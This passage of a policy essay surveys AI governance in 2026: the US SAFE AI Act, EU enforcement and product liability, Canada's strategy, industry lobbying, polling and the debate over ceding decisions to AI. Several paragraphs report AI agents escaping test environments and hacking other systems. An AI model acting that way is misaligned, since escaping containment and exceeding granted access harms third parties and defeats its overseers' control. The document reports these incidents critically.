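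The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, the provision most relevant to promises of explosive growth. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, and Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be automated by the end of that year.

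### What Brussels can already do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

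The first test of who answers for the harm may be close. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing a model before release. If they are right, the law does not apply to the stage at which these accidents happened.

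A fine goes to public funds and doesn't compensate victims. New EU rules on product liability matter more to them. From 9 December 2026, these rules cover software, including AI, and a person injured by a defective system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so the rules don't help a firm whose business fails because of a hack.

Canada's AI strategy is more specific about growth than about protection. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, reports that it sets dates for the promised jobs and a national supercomputer, but has no firm timetable for new regulation and no clear means of enforcing it.

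### The case for leaving it to the companies

The US administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Vance gave the government's reasons after the White House lunch. In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismisses the fear of machines seizing nuclear weapons and says the danger comes from careless developers. He wants to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and "build it out from there" if they fail. He accepts that careful regulation can make people safer but thinks a large new regime could make the problem worse.

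Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies signed the accord within a few weeks of the worst incidents and can revise their standards at their next meeting. A law that takes years to apply will probably miss some changes in AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process. This summer the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

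Companies have also shown restraint voluntarily. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But on the day of the lunch, Basu noted, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. Companies seem much more likely to listen to their safety staff when something has just gone wrong.

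Product liability has gaps too. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The threat of a lawsuit also adds no deterrence once the possible loss exceeds a company's assets, because a firm worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $50 trillion catastrophe than from a $1 trillion one. Liability is better suited to ordinary accidents, where someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay.

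The administration's record doesn't entirely match its argument. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. So the government can already stop a model without new legislation. That month, Trump also created a voluntary scheme for officials to review models up to 30 days before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared to the Biden requirement he had revoked. Officials finished the scheme's framework in August but didn't publish it. Flexible rules have advantages, but outsiders can't check whether companies follow rules that outsiders can't read.

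Elections provide some accountability, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI too little or too much. Lawmakers are already under pressure from constituents to slow AI down. But Canada's next election is due by October 2029, two years before the deadline for its jobs target and five years before the deadline for its adoption target, and Trump can't run again in 2028. Voters also weigh many issues at once, so a government could fail completely on AI and still win because of another issue, such as petrol prices.

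### Who supplies the words

Companies help write both the promises and the rules. In the clearest cases concerning growth, Canada's C$187 billion figure came from Microsoft and Accenture, and the European Commission based its forecast of human-level AI reasoning mostly on statements by company heads.

TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper that its GPT-3 model wasn't a high-risk system in itself, and the text the European Parliament approved didn't class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Microsoft and Google had also asked for this, so OpenAI's paper alone doesn't explain the result.

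This year the companies have moved on to drafting whole frameworks. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording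 on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

A month before the leak, Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). The leaked bill gives his suspicion some support, but suspicion of these companies is an odd reason to let them regulate themselves.

Access to officials is uneven. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 technology companies met officials in December 2025 to coordinate on the Genesis Mission. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest developers discussed the frontier rules at the White House in August, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules stayed private. Canada consulted more widely on its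 strategy and received responses from more than 11,000 people. Its officials then used language models to help sort and summarise the responses, but the models came from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have a stake in the strategy.

AI companies and their executives also spend money on politics, and people move between government and the industry. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, gave $25 million with his wife to a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, and Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and xAI. In the other direction, Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as British prime minister,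 now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and his former colleague George Osborne works for OpenAI.

None of this proves that anyone paid to have a sentence included in a government strategy. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for the companies that build it. The practical remedy is for governments to publish more, including who met whom, what they asked for and which study a growth figure came from.

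### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked about growth, regulation and superintelligence separately.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | What effect will AI have on the economy over 20 years? | 21% positive, against 69% of AI experts |
| Pew, same survey | As above | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
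| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop quickly with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

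The pattern is consistent, but the wording of the questions contributes to it. Gallup put data security, which nearly everyone likes, in the same option as AI safety. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after proof of safety. None of the questions mentions a price, such as the C$200 billion in Canada's strategy, so the answers can't show how much growth people would give up for caution. All the polls predate the hacks of July 2026.

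They do create a problem for the argument from elections. If most voters want more regulation than they have, then either elections are slow to turn that preference into policy or voters care more about other things.

### Handing over decisions

All these arrangements assume that a person or a company made the decision. In November the heads of the leading developers argued in public about whether that should always be the case. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued for keeping people in charge without naming Anthropic, which competes with both their companies.

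Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sound at the extremes. When a self-driving car hits somebody, its maker can pay and a regulator can take the cars off the road. If an AI set a country's interest rates or chose its judges, voters would have nobody to remove. Many cases fall in between, and people may move from one extreme to the other without deciding to. The software company that doubled its output didn't set out to give up control of its code, but it handed much of the review to AI once its engineers were writing more than their colleagues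 could read.
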